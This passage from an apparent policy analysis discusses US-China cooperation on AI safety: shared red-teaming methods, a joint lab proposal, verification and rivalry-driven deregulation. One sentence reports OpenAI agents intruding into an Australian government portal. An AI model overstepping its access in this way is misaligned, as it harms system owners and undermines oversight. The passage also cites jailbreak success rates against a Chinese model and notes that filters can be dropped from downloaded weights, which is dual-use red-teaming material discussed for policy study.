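Knight and Singer think the two countries can reduce the risk of sharing by discussing how to look for dangers but not what they find. They would discuss how to organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave, without revealing the specific tricks that work. They would also discuss how to run laboratory studies that measure whether AI helps people make dangerous substances. These studies can use harmless substitutes, and each country would keep private how its experts got the model to help.

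Rival countries could compare safeguards that sit outside a model, such as content filters, but anything that required access to the model's inner workings would be off limits.

The potential benefit is large if Chinese models are as vulnerable as Knight and Singer report. They cite American government research in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 model accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. It also gave harmful answers 94% of the time under standard jailbreaks, compared with 8% for similar American models. R1-0528 dates from May 2025, so the gap may have changed since.

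Sharing safety methods may not close such a gap. American developers have already published many of theirs, and DeepSeek has used at least one. If its models remain easy to misuse because it spends little on safeguards, more advice will not help much, and customers or regulators would have to give it a reason to spend more.

Knight and Singer's preferred safeguards also have a weakness in China, where most developers release their models' weights. A company can put a filter around a model that runs on its own computers, but someone who downloads the model can leave the filter out. Methods that change the model itself are harder to remove, but Knight and Singer would not discuss them.

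Critics of cooperation worry that even seemingly harmless exchanges will strengthen a rival. For example, Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. But Bucknall and colleagues also note that in 2015 a team at the laboratory invented deep residual networks, which greatly advanced AI research worldwide. Both American and Chinese companies benefited from that work.

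A talk about running a red team carries much less risk than a research laboratory. It is also unlikely to cost American developers many sales, so even a small reduction in the risk of a Chinese accident could make it worthwhile for the United States.

Knight and Singer concede that cooperation will be valuable only if China develops more technical capacity for safety work. China has started to build this capacity. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models for severe risks and found chemical and biological dangers in most of them.

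Knight and Singer also point to gene editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, China punished him and brought its rules closer to Western ones. This shows that foreign pressure can affect Chinese safety rules, but Knight and Singer claim only that Chinese and Western rules agree "on paper". China also gave up little by banning an experiment with almost no commercial or military value, and it might have to give up much more to adopt strict rules on AI.

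### A joint laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the two countries share AI itself. They argue that the loser of an AI race might face a rival with overwhelming military power, so a country that fell behind might attack before the race was over. Giving up advanced AI would remove that danger, but also its medical and economic benefits. The two countries could instead both have the best model at the same time, because one can use a copy without taking anything from the other.

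A promise to share models would be hard to believe, because either country could secretly build a better model and hand over a worse one. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose merging a leading developer from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a laboratory that both governments fund. It would hire the best researchers and build one base model, which it would adapt separately for each country. The two countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally. As long as the laboratory stayed ahead of everyone else, neither country would have to fear that the other had a better model.

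A joint laboratory does not fully solve the secrecy problem, because a cheating country could copy the joint model and improve it. Suppose the joint laboratory advances by 10 steps a year, and one country secretly runs a smaller laboratory that could manage 2 steps a year. By itself, the secret laboratory would be 8 steps behind after a year. If it could add its 2 steps to the joint model, it would be 2 steps ahead. The joint laboratory therefore makes a secret lead easier to get, but it also keeps that lead small. How much this reduces the danger depends on how much advantage a small lead gives.

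A joint AI laboratory might also fail to stay ahead of other developers. Rival countries already share the cost of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor. Bucknall and colleagues describe it as nine years behind schedule and at risk of being overtaken by private companies. Developers outside the merger would have a strong reason to try to overtake a joint AI laboratory too.

Current policy is moving away from an equal split of computing power, which would require the United States to supply what its export controls withhold. On 20 November 2026, Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none. The proposal is therefore more useful as a description of what ending the race would require than as a plan the governments might adopt soon.

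### Promises that are hard to check

The Shenzhen agreement on military AI is not in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement. An outsider could rarely tell whether an officer had made a decision or only approved what a machine recommended.

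Suppose a state gains 3 by breaking a promise and loses 10 if it is caught. It will keep the promise only if the chance of getting caught is above 30%. The chance seems much lower for the military agreement, so that promise will hold only if each side thinks human control is in its own interest. Both sides may well think so, because generals also have reason to fear a machine that starts a war by mistake.

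Better verification would allow more ambitious agreements, but the methods are not ready. Bucknall and colleagues say that ways to check how much computing power a state uses are at an early stage and would have to withstand physical tampering. Mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification do not yet work for language models.

The difficulty of verifying compliance is a strong objection to a treaty that limits AI development, but a weak one to an exchange of testing methods. A country that learns a safer way to run a laboratory study benefits from using it, whether or not the other country does the same. Governments can therefore start by exchanging methods while their scientists work on verification.

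### Safety talks and the wish to stay ahead

Each government may also suspect that the other wants to use safety talks to slow it down. China has some evidence for this. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips. The limits also covered data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. They have reportedly slowed the development of some Chinese models, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

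American officials openly want to stay ahead. After the summit, Bessent said that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and Trump said, "Whoever wins SI wins", where SI stands for "super intelligence", his preferred term. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the Chinese economist Cui Fan says the United States seems to want the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage.

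The United States limits China's access to chips without China's agreement, so it does not need safety talks to slow its rival. Exchanging testing methods would not slow either side. The suspicion that safety talks are meant to slow a rival is more reasonable when one side proposes a joint pause or a common speed limit, because a limit agreed now would preserve the current leader's advantage.

This suspicion is harder to overcome because the governments have made AI part of their trade negotiations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) confirms. This brings senior leaders and a regular schedule to the talks, but either side could hold back on safety to get a better deal on tariffs or chips. Knight and Singer instead want a narrow conversation about severe risks that continues whatever happens in the wider relationship. They would involve experts from outside government,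 such as those at Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who could keep talking when relations were bad.

The United States' willingness to talk may also depend on its lead in AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. If so, American interest could fade as China catches up, even though a close race might make cooperation more valuable. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

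### Rivalry as a reason to loosen safety rules

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that governments have come to believe they must give up safety rules to win the AI race, a view he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice." In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing to China. The ban did not become law. Abiri says the view makes sense only if looser rules create a lasting lead, safety rules slow innovation a lot, and faster innovation makes the country more secure. He disputes all three assumptions.

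His main evidence against a lasting lead is that the gap in test scores between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This fits Mozilla's later estimate of a gap of just over four months. But the systems may differ more in what they can do than their test scores suggest, and in a race even a short lead may decide who wins. The figures also do not show whether American developers would have kept their lead under stricter rules.

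Most of the evidence that safety rules do little economic harm comes from environmental regulation. Abiri cites a review that found such regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. AI rules could do more harm, because a two-month testing delay matters more when a competitor is four months behind than when products change every few years. Abiri also says that investment flows towards regulated markets, but rich countries tend to have both more investment and more rules, so the rules may not be the cause.

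His third objection is stronger. Looser rules can make it easier for criminals to misuse AI and for developers to lose control of it, and these dangers would also affect the country that loosened its rules. But the objection only explains how accidents and attacks might happen, not how much any particular rule would reduce them.

If safety rules really put a country at little disadvantage, it should adopt them without waiting for its rival, because it needs an agreement only if the disadvantage is significant. Abiri's evidence therefore supports unilateral regulation more directly than it supports cooperation.

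Recent events partly fit his account of how governments think. In September 2026 Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Two months later he accepted them, at least in principle, once Xi had agreed to them too. Yet in Shenzhen he also rejected "any form of globalist regulation". China has added to its safety rules despite the rivalry. It published an updated AI safety framework in September 2025, and in February 2026 its cyberspace agency proposed rules for AI that behaves like a person.

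Rivalry may also be an excuse for opposing safety rules. Abiri says the idea survives because companies want less oversight and politicians like simple stories. If that is the main reason, an agreement with China would remove one argument against the rules but not most of the opposition to them.

Abiri has since written about the American-Chinese dialogue in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026). He welcomes the incident channel but points out that it helps only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two countries to next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

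### Why the effects are hard to measure

To measure what cooperation achieves, researchers would need a comparison group of similar countries that did not cooperate at all. They have no such group because only two countries lead in AI, and scientists in each read and use the other's work.

Comparing the years before and after the 2026 dialogue would not isolate its effect. The dialogue began while the two governments were cutting tariffs, and the United States soon tightened its chip controls. If Chinese models become harder to misuse in 2027, the reason could be the talks, new Chinese rules, customer demands or methods that American developers had already published.

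If disasters are rare, counting them is a poor way to judge whether cooperation works. Suppose cooperation halved the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1% a year. The chance of ten years without a disaster would rise from 82% to 90%. A decade without one would be likely either way, so it would be very weak evidence that cooperation had worked.

Researchers could learn more from smaller outcomes, such as how often jailbreaks work on models from Chinese developers that take part in exchanges compared with models from those that don't. Developers that volunteer may already be more careful, so researchers would also need measurements from before the exchanges began.

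### Countries outside the leading pair

A country with no leading AI developer has no AI profits to protect, so its interests depend on how cheap, useful and safe AI products are. It therefore usually benefits when American and Chinese developers share their research, but it can lose if they only agree on how much research to do. In Neary and O'Sullivan's model, buyers in the third country were worse off when the two firms set their research budgets jointly at a spillover of 0.3. If the firms also share everything they find, those buyers' gain rises from 3.51 without cooperation to 6.48.

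Shared safety results also help smaller countries, which may not be able to afford their own tests. An official deciding whether hospitals may use a Chinese or an American model could rely on results from the network of institutes, but would learn nothing if the United States and China exchanged their methods privately.

AI accidents can also affect countries that have no place in safety talks between the United States and China. For example, when OpenAI agents intruded into an Australian government portal, Australia would not have received a warning through a channel between Washington and Beijing.

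The rivalry between the United States and China may cost other countries business. Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he carries this out, other countries will lose investment and may have less control over the computers they depend on. The new American export controls also stop data centres in third countries from renting advanced chips to Chinese customers.

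Knight and Singer think Britain could help by discussing risks separately with the United States and China, because its AI Security Institute has technical expertise and Britain has good relations with both countries. But China may not see Britain as neutral, since the institute has tested models jointly with its American counterpart.

A few countries have influence because the United States and China need what they make. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes equipment for producing chips. El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers called for international rules on military AI and supported a role for the United Nations. The Dutch minister also opposed an American bill to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China, saying his country makes its own decisions on export controls.
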